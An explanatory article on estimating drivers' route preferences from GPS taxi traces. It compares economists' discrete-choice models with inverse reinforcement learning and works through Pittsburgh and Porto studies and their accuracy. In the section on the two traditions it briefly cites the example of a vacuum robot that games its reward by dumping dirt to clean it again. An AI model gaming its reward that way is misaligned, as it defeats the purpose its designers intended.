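# Inferring drivers' preferences from the routes they take

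## What would it mean for a route to reveal what a driver values?

Satellite positioning (GPS) devices in taxis, phones and private cars log a vehicle's position every few seconds, and researchers can use the log to reconstruct which roads the driver took. Transport economists and computer scientists use these records to estimate how much drivers mind a minute of delay, a left turn, a toll or a stretch of narrow road. This is the reverse of route planning, which starts with what matters to the driver and computes the best route.

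A taxi driver could reach the station in 10 minutes but takes a road that needs 12. Perhaps she dislikes left turns, and the short route has three. Perhaps she saw a queue ahead. She may not know that the short route exists. The meter may be running, so that a longer trip pays better, or the passenger may have asked to go along the river. These five explanations support very different conclusions about what she values, but the GPS trace looks the same in all of them. If there was a queue, the short route might have taken 15 minutes that day, so she would have saved three minutes by avoiding it, even though she seems to have given up two.

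Drivers like her are common. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research on 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers. Only 35% of those routes were the fastest according to a popular commercial route planner, so something besides the planner's estimated travel time is needed to explain the other two-thirds or so.

### The terms, applied to one trip

Route choice is the selection of one path through a road network between a given origin and destination. A feature is a recorded property of a road or turn, here the minutes and the left turns. A weight is the estimated cost to the driver of one unit of a feature. The cost of a route is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Computer scientists more often work with the negative of the cost, called the reward, which the model assigns to each step of the route.

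Suppose the driver adds a penalty of *w* minutes to a route's travel time for each left turn. The short route then totals 10 + 3*w*, and the long one, which has no left turns, totals 12. If she took the long route because its total was lower, 10 + 3*w* must be more than 12, so *w* is more than two thirds of a minute, and she would drive over 40 seconds longer to avoid one left turn. This trip sets only a lower limit, so *w* could be 41 seconds or ten minutes. Other trips narrow the range. If she accepts a single left turn the next day to save 90 seconds, *w* must be between 40 and 90 seconds.

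More trips do not always help, though. A weight is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose a city had traffic lights at every left turn and nowhere else. Then no number of trips could separate a driver's dislike of turning left from a dislike of waiting at lights.

The inequality also depends on the choice set, meaning the routes the driver could have taken or actually considered. If she had never heard of the 10-minute route, she did not turn it down, and the bound on *w* disappears. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model route and activity choices, points out that real networks contain enormous numbers of overlapping paths and that the analyst does not observe which of them a traveller considered.

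The queue is a confounder, an unrecorded circumstance that affects the choice and correlates with a recorded feature. Cars waiting to turn left across traffic tend to hold up the cars behind them, so an analyst who has data on left turns but not queues will attribute the effect of the queue to the turn and estimate *w* too high. Queues that formed at random across the city would mostly add noise. The meter and the passenger cause different problems. The analyst could easily include the fare in the cost as a feature if the trace contained it, but the wish to see the river is the passenger's rather than the driver's.

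Everything so far concerns revealed preferences, which the analyst infers from what someone did. Stated preferences come from answers to questions, including questions about hypothetical choices. Besides recording taxis, Ziebart and colleagues collected stated preferences from 21 college students. They showed the students maps with familiar endpoints and several marked routes, and asked which route they would take in each of six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snowfall. For the pair of endpoints the students knew best, none of the seven routes got more than eight votes in any situation, and only six students chose the same route in all six situations. Researchers can vary the weather and time of day in a questionnaire, which they can't do when recording trips by GPS, but the students didn't have to drive the routes they chose.

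### Two traditions

Economists came to this problem by studying what people buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that social scientists should make do with rankings, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018) states the resulting rule that a rational consumer must prefer the chosen bundle of goods to any bundle that costs less. If we apply this rule to routes, with travel time in place of price, the driver must like the 10-minute route less than the slower one she chose.

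According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not accepted Samuelson's position in full, and the dominant view now seems to be that a preference is an evaluation in someone's mind. On that view, a choice is evidence of a preference, but it can mislead. Anyone who thinks it matters whether the taxi driver knew about the short route already accepts this view.

Samuelson's consumer can buy a little more sugar or a little less, but a driver takes one road or another. Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, developed the tools for such all-or-nothing choices. He began in 1965, Econlib relates, when a graduate student asked for help with data on where California's highway department had put its freeways. McFadden's own account in ACCESS Magazine starts from the observation that tastes differ, so that the same self-interest leads some people to one option and some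 to another, and a change in cost moves the point at which people switch. In the theory that grew out of this, random utility, the value of option *i* to a traveller is

*U*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *V*ᵢ is the part the analyst builds from features and weights, and *ε*ᵢ is everything about the option that the traveller responds to and the analyst cannot see. The traveller picks the option with the highest *U*. The analyst, who knows only *V*, can give no more than probabilities. This changes how the analyst treats an odd trip. In the arithmetic above, one detour that contradicted the bounds on *w* would have sunk the whole model, while under random utility it is merely improbable.

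Later economists extended the theory from single choices to sequences in which each choice affects the options that follow. Transport researchers use a version called recursive logit, which models a route as a series of choices about which road to take next.

In artificial intelligence, researchers first worked in the opposite direction, from rewards to behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but somebody has to specify the reward first, which can be surprisingly hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of working out the reward from the behaviour.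 According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use he had in mind was modelling humans and animals, whose rewards nobody knows how to specify. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three methods for inferring rewards but found that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward that would make observed behaviour good. It attracted AI researchers as more than a modelling tool, because a machine that could learn what people want by watching them would not need anyone to spell it out. Russell later made learning preferences from human behaviour one of his principles for designing machines that serve people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to the simplest form of IRL. The first is that a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every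 morning could start wanting coffee itself, when it should learn to bring coffee to its owner. They consider that easy to fix. The harder problem is that IRL assumes people are doing the task efficiently, whereas a person who wanted to teach the robot would explain things and show where the spare beans are. GPS traces are an extreme case of this, since a driver on a shift is not trying to teach anyone.

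The two traditions ended up with nearly the same equations but interpret them differently. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that a common form of IRL and the economists' models of sequential choice yield the same formula for the probability of each action. In the economists' models, the driver always takes what is best for her and looks erratic only because the analyst cannot see all her reasons. In the common form of IRL, she deliberately randomises her choices, and at least one early IRL method treats the variation as failure to optimise. So an analyst may attribute a 12-minute trip that the weights cannot explain to a hidden reason under one model and to a mistake under another.

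### Four things to do with the estimates

Predicting the driver's next route requires the least from the data. She only has to keep behaving as she has in similar conditions, and we do not need to know her reasons. Rawat and Rust note that models which only summarise behaviour do not even require the assumption that people are rational.

A model can also predict choices accurately while getting people's preferences wrong. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team forecast how many commuters would use BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many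 would keep using buses. The accurate total was therefore weak evidence that the model had weighted people's preferences correctly.

Recommending a route based on a driver's past choices also requires assuming that those choices are worth repeating. Suppose she took the 12-minute road because she did not know about the 10-minute one. The best prediction for tomorrow is still the 12-minute road, but the best recommendation is the 10-minute one. If she was driving a taxi and took the longer road to raise the fare, a private motorist has no reason to copy her. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend the routes an efficient taxi driver would take, but found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess, so they tested predictions instead. That is a sensible substitute as long as the drivers' routes were good, which the test cannot establish. Recommendations can still be useful when the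 system is wrong about some causes. If drivers avoid left turns because of queues, a navigation system that attributes their choices to the turns themselves will still give decent advice while the queues stay at the left turns.

Measuring a trade-off leaves much less room for error, because each weight has to be right by itself. The best-known example is the value of time, the money a traveller would give up to save an hour of travel. A driver who pays a $1 toll to save two minutes appears to value an hour at $30 or more. But if the toll road is also smoother and less stressful, the driver paid part of the dollar for comfort, and the figure is too high. Tran and colleagues write that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences". For path-based models of this kind, they say such numbers are meaningful only if the model has the right choice set, form of cost function,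 and scale, and correctly handles unseen factors that correlate with the features.

The extra assumptions let researchers answer questions about situations that have not occurred yet. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour revealed little about what a cut would do, so economists first estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated lower taxes. A city considering its first road toll faces much the same problem.

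Judging what is good for the driver requires a further, non-statistical assumption that people are better off when they get what they prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold this for every preference, though several defend refined versions, for instance by counting only the preferences a person would keep if well informed. Eleven of the 21 students in Pittsburgh, for example, said that they liked driving above the speed limit. An analyst could estimate that preference perfectly and still not know whether a route that lets them speed is good for them.

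### Why driving became a test case

Driving suits these methods better than most human behaviour does. Usually, the analyst seldom knows what a person was trying to achieve or what else was possible, and sees each important decision only once. A finished trip has a known destination, so at least the immediate goal is rarely in doubt. Digital maps show the roads and the permitted turns. The same driver also makes similar choices many times a day, and those choices affect time, fuel and sometimes income.

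The mathematics is also easier on roads because a driver who turns into a street ends up in that street. In many economic problems, an action has uncertain results, so the analyst must work out what people believed would happen as well as what they wanted. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of one IRL study of taxis in Shanghai to this certainty and to the study's modest aim of matching observed routes. Travel time is still uncertain, however, so drivers' choices also depend on how long they expect a street to take.

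Arora and Doshi count route prediction for taxis among the first attempts to use IRL to predict what somebody else would do. The data have since grown from the 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and Rawat and Rust believe the Google Maps study is the largest published application of IRL in a real-world setting. Taxi drivers are useful to study partly because they know their city. Half of those in Pittsburgh had driven a cab for nine years or more. If a taxi driver doesn't take the 10-minute route, ignorance of it is a less likely explanation than it would be for a visitor. But the driver may have been influenced by the running meter, which hardly anyone else on the road has.

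## How are preferences calculated from GPS traces?

In Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over three months the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles, and the loggers stored a position every 6 to 10 seconds while a cab was moving. The data contained only times and coordinates, so the researchers had to work out the roads, trips and destinations before they could estimate any preferences. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxis, gives more detail on several of the steps.

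### From positions to trips

At 30 miles an hour, a cab travels about 80 to 130 metres between GPS readings, far enough to pass a junction, and each reading can be several metres off. Map matching means working out from these readings which sequence of roads the cab took. The digital map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, with over 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next.

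The researchers used a particle filter, a program that simulates a large number of imaginary cabs driving around the map. Between GPS readings, every imaginary cab drives on, changing speed about as much as real cabs do. When the next reading arrives, the program copies the imaginary cabs close to it and drops most of those far away. After several readings, the remaining cabs have usually followed the same roads. Imaginary cabs can only go where the map allows, so they can't jump from a bridge to the street underneath. Matching each reading to the nearest road would be simpler but could produce such jumps.

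Errors at this stage can later look like preferences. Suppose a slow service road runs beside a highway, and the filter puts some of the highway trips on the service road. Drivers will seem to avoid the highway, and the estimated cost of highway driving will be too high. *Revisiting Route Choice Modeling* points to a high risk of bias when researchers match GPS records to a network. Tran and colleagues therefore model GPS error separately from the driver's choices, by giving each possible GPS record a probability for a given route. The Pittsburgh calculation doesn't model GPS error and treats the matched route as the one the driver took.

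The researchers next cut each log into trips, because a route needs an origin and a destination. They ended a trip wherever a cab had moved slowly, or not at all, for long enough. This is difficult with taxis, because letting a passenger out can take no longer than waiting at a red light. If the time limit is too short, the program cuts a trip in two at the light. This does limited damage, because any part of a best route is also the best route between its own endpoints. If the limit is too long, the program joins two fares into one trip. A driver who took one passenger north to the hospital and the next one south to the station then appears to have gone to the station by way of the hospital.

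Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their about 13,000 trips because they were too noisy, too cyclic or shorter than ten road segments. Dropping trips that loop back on themselves removes many cases where separate fares were joined into one trip, but it also removes drivers who got lost or circled to run up the fare. The remaining trips therefore probably look more purposeful than taxi driving is.

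A study of taxi data from Porto, Portugal, started with far more trips and kept a far smaller share. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Taxi Service Trajectory* (2015) contains 1,710,671 records from all 442 of the city's taxis. Each record is one completed trip, so researchers don't have to guess where the passenger got out. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used a particle filter to match these records to a map. They removed trips that had missing data, lasted under two minutes, contained a loop, or went more than 15 kilometres from the city, as well as trips for which the filter did not settle on a route. That left 19,359 paths, about 1% of the source.

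Snoswell and colleagues do not report how many trips each rule removed. The breakdown matters because missing data might affect trips more or less at random, whereas map matching is more likely to fail where tall buildings or tunnels disturb the signal. If failed matching accounts for most of the removed trips, the remaining trips under-represent driving on those streets.

### Which routes did the driver turn down?

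To estimate a weight, the analyst has to compare the chosen route with the routes the driver did not take. Transport economists usually list several plausible routes for each trip, for instance by finding the shortest one, deleting a road from it and searching again. Then they look for the weights that make the drivers' choices from these lists as probable as possible.

Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, show how wrong the estimates can be. They simulated travellers on a small network with 15 routes. Because they set the travellers' preferences themselves, they knew that each unit of travel time lowered a route's utility by 2.00. They then estimated this weight from the simulated trips, using lists of different lengths.

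| Routes on the list | Estimated cost of a unit of travel time (true value 2.00) |
|---|---|
| 5 | −3.35 |
| 8 | −2.00 |
| 12 | 2.06 |
| All 15 | 2.15 |

With the two shortest lists, travellers seem to prefer slower routes. The estimation procedure never converged in these cases, and the reason is that analysts add the route the traveller took if it is missing from the list. A slow route outside the standard five therefore appears only on trips where somebody chose it, and the estimate can fit this only by making slowness attractive. The same would happen with the taxi driver who has a 10-minute and a 12-minute route if the analyst listed the 12-minute route only on the days she took it.

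In a second simulation, the travellers ignored the three slowest routes. The model that covered all 15 routes still estimated the penalty for travel time at 2.04, and the models that used short lists still got the sign wrong. Zimmermann and Frejinger conclude that leaving out relevant routes can be harmful, while including irrelevant ones did not interfere with estimation here. However, the three ignored routes were so slow that hardly anyone would have taken them. The simulation doesn't cover a traveller who has never heard of the best route. A model that includes every route would wrongly treat that route as one she rejected.

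Researchers can also correct for the list if they know how likely their procedure was to produce it. They adjust the probabilities so that the estimates approach the true weights as the data grow. But according to Zimmermann and Frejinger, nobody has worked out how to apply this correction when predicting routes. Defenders of lists also point out that models covering every path predict some trips with loops.

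*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) introduced recursive logit, a model that doesn't need a list of candidate routes. It covers every path through the network, including the infinitely many in which a driver goes round the block any number of times. These loops matter little. On a network of four junctions with one road leading back to the start, Zimmermann and Frejinger calculated that about 3% of trips would contain a loop and fewer than 0.1% would contain two or more.

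Maximum-entropy IRL, the Pittsburgh method, can also cover every path up to a given length. In the companion paper's experiments, however, Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a smaller class of "reasonably good paths", which saved time and limited loops. They do not define "reasonably good". If the class left out routes that drivers often used, the weights could be biased in the same way as weights calculated from a short list of routes.

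### Matching what drivers did

The companion paper describes a route by 22 features: the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. One example in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* has 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 miles of major streets, 0.3 miles of local streets, one hard left turn and 25 junctions without a turn. If *f*ₖ(*r*) is the amount of feature *k* on route *r* and *θ*ₖ is its weight, the cost of the route is

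*C*(*r*) = *θ*₁*f*₁(*r*) + *θ*₂*f*₂(*r*) + … 

To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues start from a condition that the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004. If a driver's trips in a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges, the model should produce the same totals, on average, for the same origins and destinations. This condition is useful because the average cost of a set of trips depends only on the average amount of each feature. If the model matches those amounts, it also matches the average cost, whatever the driver's true weights are.

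Matching the totals leaves a lot open. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one drive 136 miles in circles on the interstate and cross 12 bridges. The totals would be right and the routes absurd. Ziebart and colleagues rule this out with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

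*H* = −Σ *P*(*r*) ln *P*(*r*)

where the sum runs over all routes. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities that match the totals, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy. The model then favours one route over another only as far as the observed features require.

The solution takes a few lines of calculus. To maximise *H* while keeping the average of each feature at its observed value, attach a multiplier *θ*ₖ to each feature, and another multiplier, *η*, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each *P*(*r*) is zero:

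−ln *P*(*r*) − 1 − *C*(*r*) − *η* = 0

Solving for *P*(*r*) gives

*P*(*r*) = exp(−*C*(*r*)) / *Z*

where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*, and *Z* is the sum of exp(−*C*) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the weights. Routes with the same cost are equally likely, and the probability of a route falls exponentially as its cost rises. For any two routes, only the difference in cost matters:

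*P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*) = exp(*C*(*b*) − *C*(*a*))

Suppose drivers choose between a 10-minute route and a 12-minute route with the same number of turns, and 73% take the faster one. The ratio of 73 to 27 is about 2.7, or *e* to the power 1, so the slower route's penalty must be about 1 unit higher. The two extra minutes account for the whole difference, so each minute has a weight of about 0.5.

Now suppose that the 10-minute route has two left turns, the 12-minute route has none, and drivers split evenly. An even split means equal costs:

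10 × 0.5 + 2 × *θ*(left) = 12 × 0.5

The weight of a left turn is therefore 0.5, the same as the weight of a minute, so drivers would accept up to one extra minute to avoid a left turn.

The taxi driver from the beginning chose a 12-minute route with no left turns over a 10-minute route with three. With these weights, the 10-minute route has a total penalty of 6.5 and the 12-minute route has 6, so the model gives her choice a probability of 62%. Her trip is therefore unremarkable, as is that of a colleague who takes the shorter route, which has a probability of 38%.

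The formula also assumes that two extra minutes matter equally on short and long trips. It predicts the same 73% split between routes of 60 and 62 minutes, though many drivers would hardly notice the difference. It also assumes that all drivers have the same weights. The even split could come from drivers who all consider a left turn about as bad as an extra minute, or from a group in which half hate left turns and half don't mind them.

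### Finding the weights in a whole city

With two routes, we can solve for the weights by hand. With thousands of trips and 22 features, a computer starts with a guess and improves it step by step. At each step it calculates how the probability of the observed trips would change if it changed each weight a little. This slope, or gradient, has a simple form. Expressed for the reward per unit of a feature, which is the negative of its cost, it is

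observed amount of the feature − expected amount of the feature

where "expected" means the average under the model's current probabilities. The observed amount appears because a higher reward for a feature makes the trips that contain it more probable. The expected amount appears because the higher reward also raises *Z*, and with it the appeal of every competing route that has the feature.

In the first comparison above, the average observed trip takes 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 12 = 10.54 minutes. If the computer starts with a weight of zero, both routes are equally likely and the expected trip takes 11 minutes. The gradient is 10.54 − 11 = −0.46, so the weight, which is the reward per minute, should fall. At a weight of −0.5, the expected trip also takes 10.54 minutes, so the gradient is zero and the search ends. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same street, any point where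 the gradient is zero is a best fit, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

The expected amounts take the most computation because they require the probabilities of all routes, and a city has far too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two sweeps over the map. A small network from Zimmermann and Frejinger's tutorial shows how the sweeps work. Drivers go from junction A to junction D. Two roads lead there directly, with costs of 2 and 6. A third road goes from A to B and has a cost of 1. From B, drivers can go straight to D at a cost of 2, or take two roads through C, each with a cost of 1.5.

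The backward pass starts at the destination and gives each junction a score, which is the sum of exp(−cost) over all ways of getting from there to D. The score of D itself is 1. For the other junctions, the computer multiplies exp(−cost) for each outgoing road by the score of the junction at its far end, and adds up the results:

- C: exp(−1.5) × 1 = 0.223
- B: exp(−2) × 1 + exp(−1.5) × 0.223 = 0.185
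- A: exp(−2) × 1 + exp(−6) × 1 + exp(−1) × 0.185 = 0.206

The score of A is *Z*, the sum over all complete routes, which the computer has found without listing them. The forward pass starts at the origin and adds up all ways of reaching each junction, giving B a forward score of exp(−1) = 0.368. To find the share of trips that use the road from B to C, the computer multiplies the forward score of B, the road's own exp(−cost) and the backward score of C, then divides by *Z*. This gives 0.368 × 0.223 × 0.223 / 0.206, or about 8.9% of trips. The computer does this for every road, multiplies each share by the road's features and adds up the results to get the expected amounts. The amount of computation grows with the number of roads and the length of the trips, not with the number of routes.

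Snoswell and colleagues found that the companion paper's published version of these sweeps only approximates the expected amounts, and Ziebart confirmed this. On a test problem with 16 positions, where the true rewards were known, their exact version had an error of 55 and the published one had an error of 634. Moves in that test had partly random results, unlike turns on a road network, so we can't tell from this comparison how far off the Pittsburgh weights were. In Porto, their exact method took about eight hours on a 24-core computer to estimate one set of weights.

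For Pittsburgh, the computer picked a random trip, ran the two sweeps and multiplied every weight by a factor that depended on the gradient. The factor is always positive, so each weight keeps its initial sign. If the model starts by treating a feature as something drivers avoid, training can shrink that feature's weight almost to zero but can't turn it into something drivers seek out.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* also uses a separate feature for each road segment, and features that apply only at certain times, so that a mile of interstate can have a different weight in the morning rush hour. With so many features, the model could reproduce the training trips almost perfectly but learn little that applies to other trips. The researchers therefore applied a penalty that grows with the square of each weight, which keeps rarely used features from getting large weights. They pooled the trips of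 all 25 drivers, estimated one set of weights from 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. In the companion paper, they used only 20% for estimation.

To make the weights readable, the researchers converted them to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles an hour, so a mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds. The companion paper adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The features record miles in each speed band, not minutes, so the penalty for a mile on a local street includes both the extra time it takes and any dislike of local streets. Even a driver who cares only about time would have a high penalty for local streets.

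### The economists' route to the same numbers

Recursive logit treats a route as a series of choices between roads, rather than one choice between whole routes. At each junction, the driver picks the best road leading out, taking into account how good the rest of the trip is likely to be from there. Each road's utility is a fixed part plus a random term, as in random utility models. The driver sees the random terms for the roads leading out of a junction when she arrives there, but for roads further on, she knows only what random terms to expect on average.

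Suppose that the random terms are independent of one another and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, always with the same spread. Let *V*(*s*) be the value she can expect from junction *s* onwards, with *V* = 0 at the destination. Then the probability that she takes the road from *s* to *t* is

*P*(*t* | *s*) = exp(−*c*(*s*,*t*) + *V*(*t*) − *V*(*s*))

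where *c*(*s*,*t*) is the cost of the road, in units that set the scale of the random terms to 1. The probability of a complete route is the product of these choices. When we multiply them, the exponents add up, and the value of each junction along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value at the origin survives:

*P*(*r*) = exp(−*C*(*r*) − *V*(origin))

This is the maximum-entropy formula, with exp(*V*(origin)) in place of *Z*. Zimmermann and Frejinger work out both versions for the four-junction network:

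| Route | Cost | Comparing whole routes | Choosing at each junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D, short road | 2 | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| A–B–D | 3 | 24.2% | 33.1% × 73.1% = 24.2% |
| A–B–C–D | 4 | 8.9% | 33.1% × 26.9% = 8.9% |
| A–D, long road | 6 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The equality requires more than the Gumbel distribution. According to Tran and colleagues, costs must add up along the route, the result of every turn must be certain, the driver must not discount later costs, and she must be sure to reach the destination eventually. No loop may be so attractive that she would keep driving round it. Under these conditions, the methods differ mainly in how they calculate the scores. The backward pass in the Pittsburgh study approximates them by repeating the calculation a fixed number of times, while Fosgerau and colleagues noticed that the scores are the solution to a system of linear equations, which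 a computer can solve exactly.

The two traditions still disagree about whether the randomness represents hidden reasons or deliberate randomising. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for a closely related pair of models, no number of observed choices can settle this. In the Pittsburgh derivation, the randomness instead came originally from the analysts' choice to assume no more about the routes than the features supported. Ziebart and colleagues also describe drivers as minimising their costs imperfectly, which suggests that the randomness represents mistakes.

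The same data and weights can imply that closing a road hurts drivers or helps them, depending on why they chose it. Suppose the city closes the 12-minute road in the first comparison, and traffic on the 10-minute road stays the same. If the 27% who used the 12-minute road had good reasons that day, the closure hurts them. In recursive logit, the value of having both roads is ln(exp(−5) + exp(−6)) = −4.69, and the value of having only the faster one is −5. The loss of 0.31 is worth about 38 seconds to the average driver. If the 27% simply made a mistake, the closure helps them, and the average trip gets 32 seconds shorter.

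Both methods also have a weakness when routes overlap. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Some earlier IRL models based the choice at each junction only on the best way to continue. They would assign half the drivers to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, with different shares for the return trip. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third in both directions, which the researchers consider an advantage.

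Whether two routes count as separate options depends on how much they have in common. Suppose a driver has three equally attractive routes, two of which differ only in which side of a small square they pass. Drivers probably think of those two as one route, so together they should get half the traffic, and the third route should get the other half. *A Nested Recursive Logit Model for Route Choice Analysis* (2014) criticizes recursive logit because it treats every path as a separate option and cannot properly represent what overlapping paths have in common.

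The left-turn example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 10-minute route passes such a square, so that the map contains two versions of it, while drivers behave as before. The model now has two fast routes and one slow one, so it would predict that more than 73% of drivers go fast. To match the observed share, the weight of a minute has to drop from 0.5 to 0.15. The even split in the second comparison then requires a left turn to be equivalent to 3.3 minutes instead of one.

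The nested version of recursive logit reduces the problem by letting the spread of the random terms differ between roads, but its equations are no longer linear. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a study of cyclists in which recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours.

### What neural networks change

All the models so far multiply each feature by a fixed weight. A left turn therefore reduces the reward by the same amount on a quiet street as on a main road, and the fifth left turn reduces it as much as the first. Researchers can add a separate feature for left turns on main roads, or for those made at night, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to manage. A neural network can learn such combinations from the data. It takes in a road's features and outputs the road's reward, without giving any feature a fixed weight.

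In the simplest version, the computer still runs the backward and forward passes and compares how often drivers used each road with how often the model predicted they would. Instead of 22 weights, it now adjusts the network's many internal settings to raise the reward of roads that drivers used more than predicted and lower the reward of roads they used less than predicted. The search can now end at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the passes still take a long time on a large map.

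Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, fit a more flexible model to GPS data from taxis in Shanghai. The reward for a road can also depend on the circumstances of the trip, including the destination. The linear models use the destination only to work out which roads lead there, and a given road has the same reward for everyone on it. In Zhao and Liang's model, drivers may care about different things near the end of a trip than at the start.

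The researchers also avoided scoring the whole map for every destination each time the reward changed. They used adversarial IRL, in which one network generates routes by choosing a turn at each junction, and a second learns to distinguish these routes from those of real taxis. Training improves the two networks in turn, and the researchers obtain the reward from the second network.

As a result, some of the earlier guarantees no longer hold. In the linear models, the backward pass gives a score of zero to any road from which the driver cannot reach the destination, so predicted routes never enter a dead end. Tran and colleagues point out that a neural network can choose well at individual junctions and still produce a route that doesn't reach the destination. Zhao and Liang also discount future rewards by 1% per step, mainly to make the computation easier. With discounting, the values of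 the junctions along the way no longer cancel exactly, so the probability of a route is no longer a simple function of its total cost.

The extra time a driver would accept to avoid a left turn is also harder to obtain. In the linear model, it is one weight divided by another. With a neural network, the analyst has to add a left turn to a particular trip, see how much the reward falls, and find how many extra minutes would lower it by the same amount. The answer may be 20 seconds on one street and two minutes on another, and it may change with the destination. This is an improvement if drivers do mind some left turns more than others. But Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can also fit errors in the observations. Suppose the particle filter often puts cabs on the service road when they were on the highway. A neural network with enough detail about each location can reproduce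 the error by learning a preference for that one service road, whereas a model with 22 weights can do so only by changing its weights for similar roads all over the city.

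## How well do the learned preferences predict routes?

Researchers usually test a set of weights by holding back some of the recorded trips and checking how well the weights predict them. Ziebart and colleagues held back 20% of their Pittsburgh taxi trips and used them to test predictions of the next turn, the whole route and the destination.

### The next turn

In the first test, the program received a taxi's position and destination and predicted which way the driver would go at the next junction, for 55,725 choices in all. The researchers left out junctions with only one way out; including them would have made every method look better. Such junctions had made up 28% of the decisions in one earlier study and 95% in another.

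Random guesses would have been right 46.4% of the time. The main comparison was with Markov models, which predict each turn from what taxis did at the same junction on earlier trips. One version uses only trips that reached the junction by the same last few roads, and it predicted at most 86.2% of the turns. Another uses only trips that ended in the same part of the city as the current trip. Its best result was 85.8%, when the whole map counted as one part and the destination therefore had no effect. Its accuracy fell to 59.3% when the map was divided into four million squares, because few earlier trips through a junction had ended in the same square.

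The IRL model predicted 91.0% of the turns, and 93.2% when it also used the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports. It can use the exact destination, even an address that no taxi has visited, because it predicts routes from learned preferences for roads.

The IRL model made half as many mistakes as the best Markov model. But its 93.2% accuracy is for single turns, and after each wrong prediction the test restarts from the road the driver actually took. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get every turn right on only 12% of trips with 30 junctions to predict.

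### The whole route

For the second test, the program received only the two endpoints. The researchers measured how much of the distance the predicted and real routes had in common, and how often they shared at least 90% of it. The 90% measure ignores small differences, such as those caused by GPS errors.

| Method | Distance in common | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
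| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| IRL | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The ten-point lead over the fastest route may partly reflect the IRL model's extra information, not just that drivers care about more than time. The model had the time of day and traffic reports, while the researchers estimated travel times only from each road's length and speed category, such as 25 to 34 miles an hour. These estimates leave out traffic lights and rush hours. For this reason, Tran and colleagues recommend giving competing models the same information.

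The IRL model's penalty for a mile of street includes the time it takes to drive. If traffic lights turn a two-minute mile into a three-minute one, the model can learn the longer time. It will then predict routes better than the fastest-route rule does, even for a driver who cares only about time. The model's lead over the rule therefore reflects both better estimates of travel time and any preferences for other things, and the test can't separate the two.

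The third test used the weights to predict a taxi's destination from the part of the trip driven so far. If that part would be a strange way to reach the airport, the airport becomes less likely. After the first 20% of a trip, the IRL model's prediction was 5.8 kilometres off on average, compared with 7.3 for the best version of a competing method that assumes people head efficiently towards their destination. After 80% of the trip, both were about 4 kilometres off.

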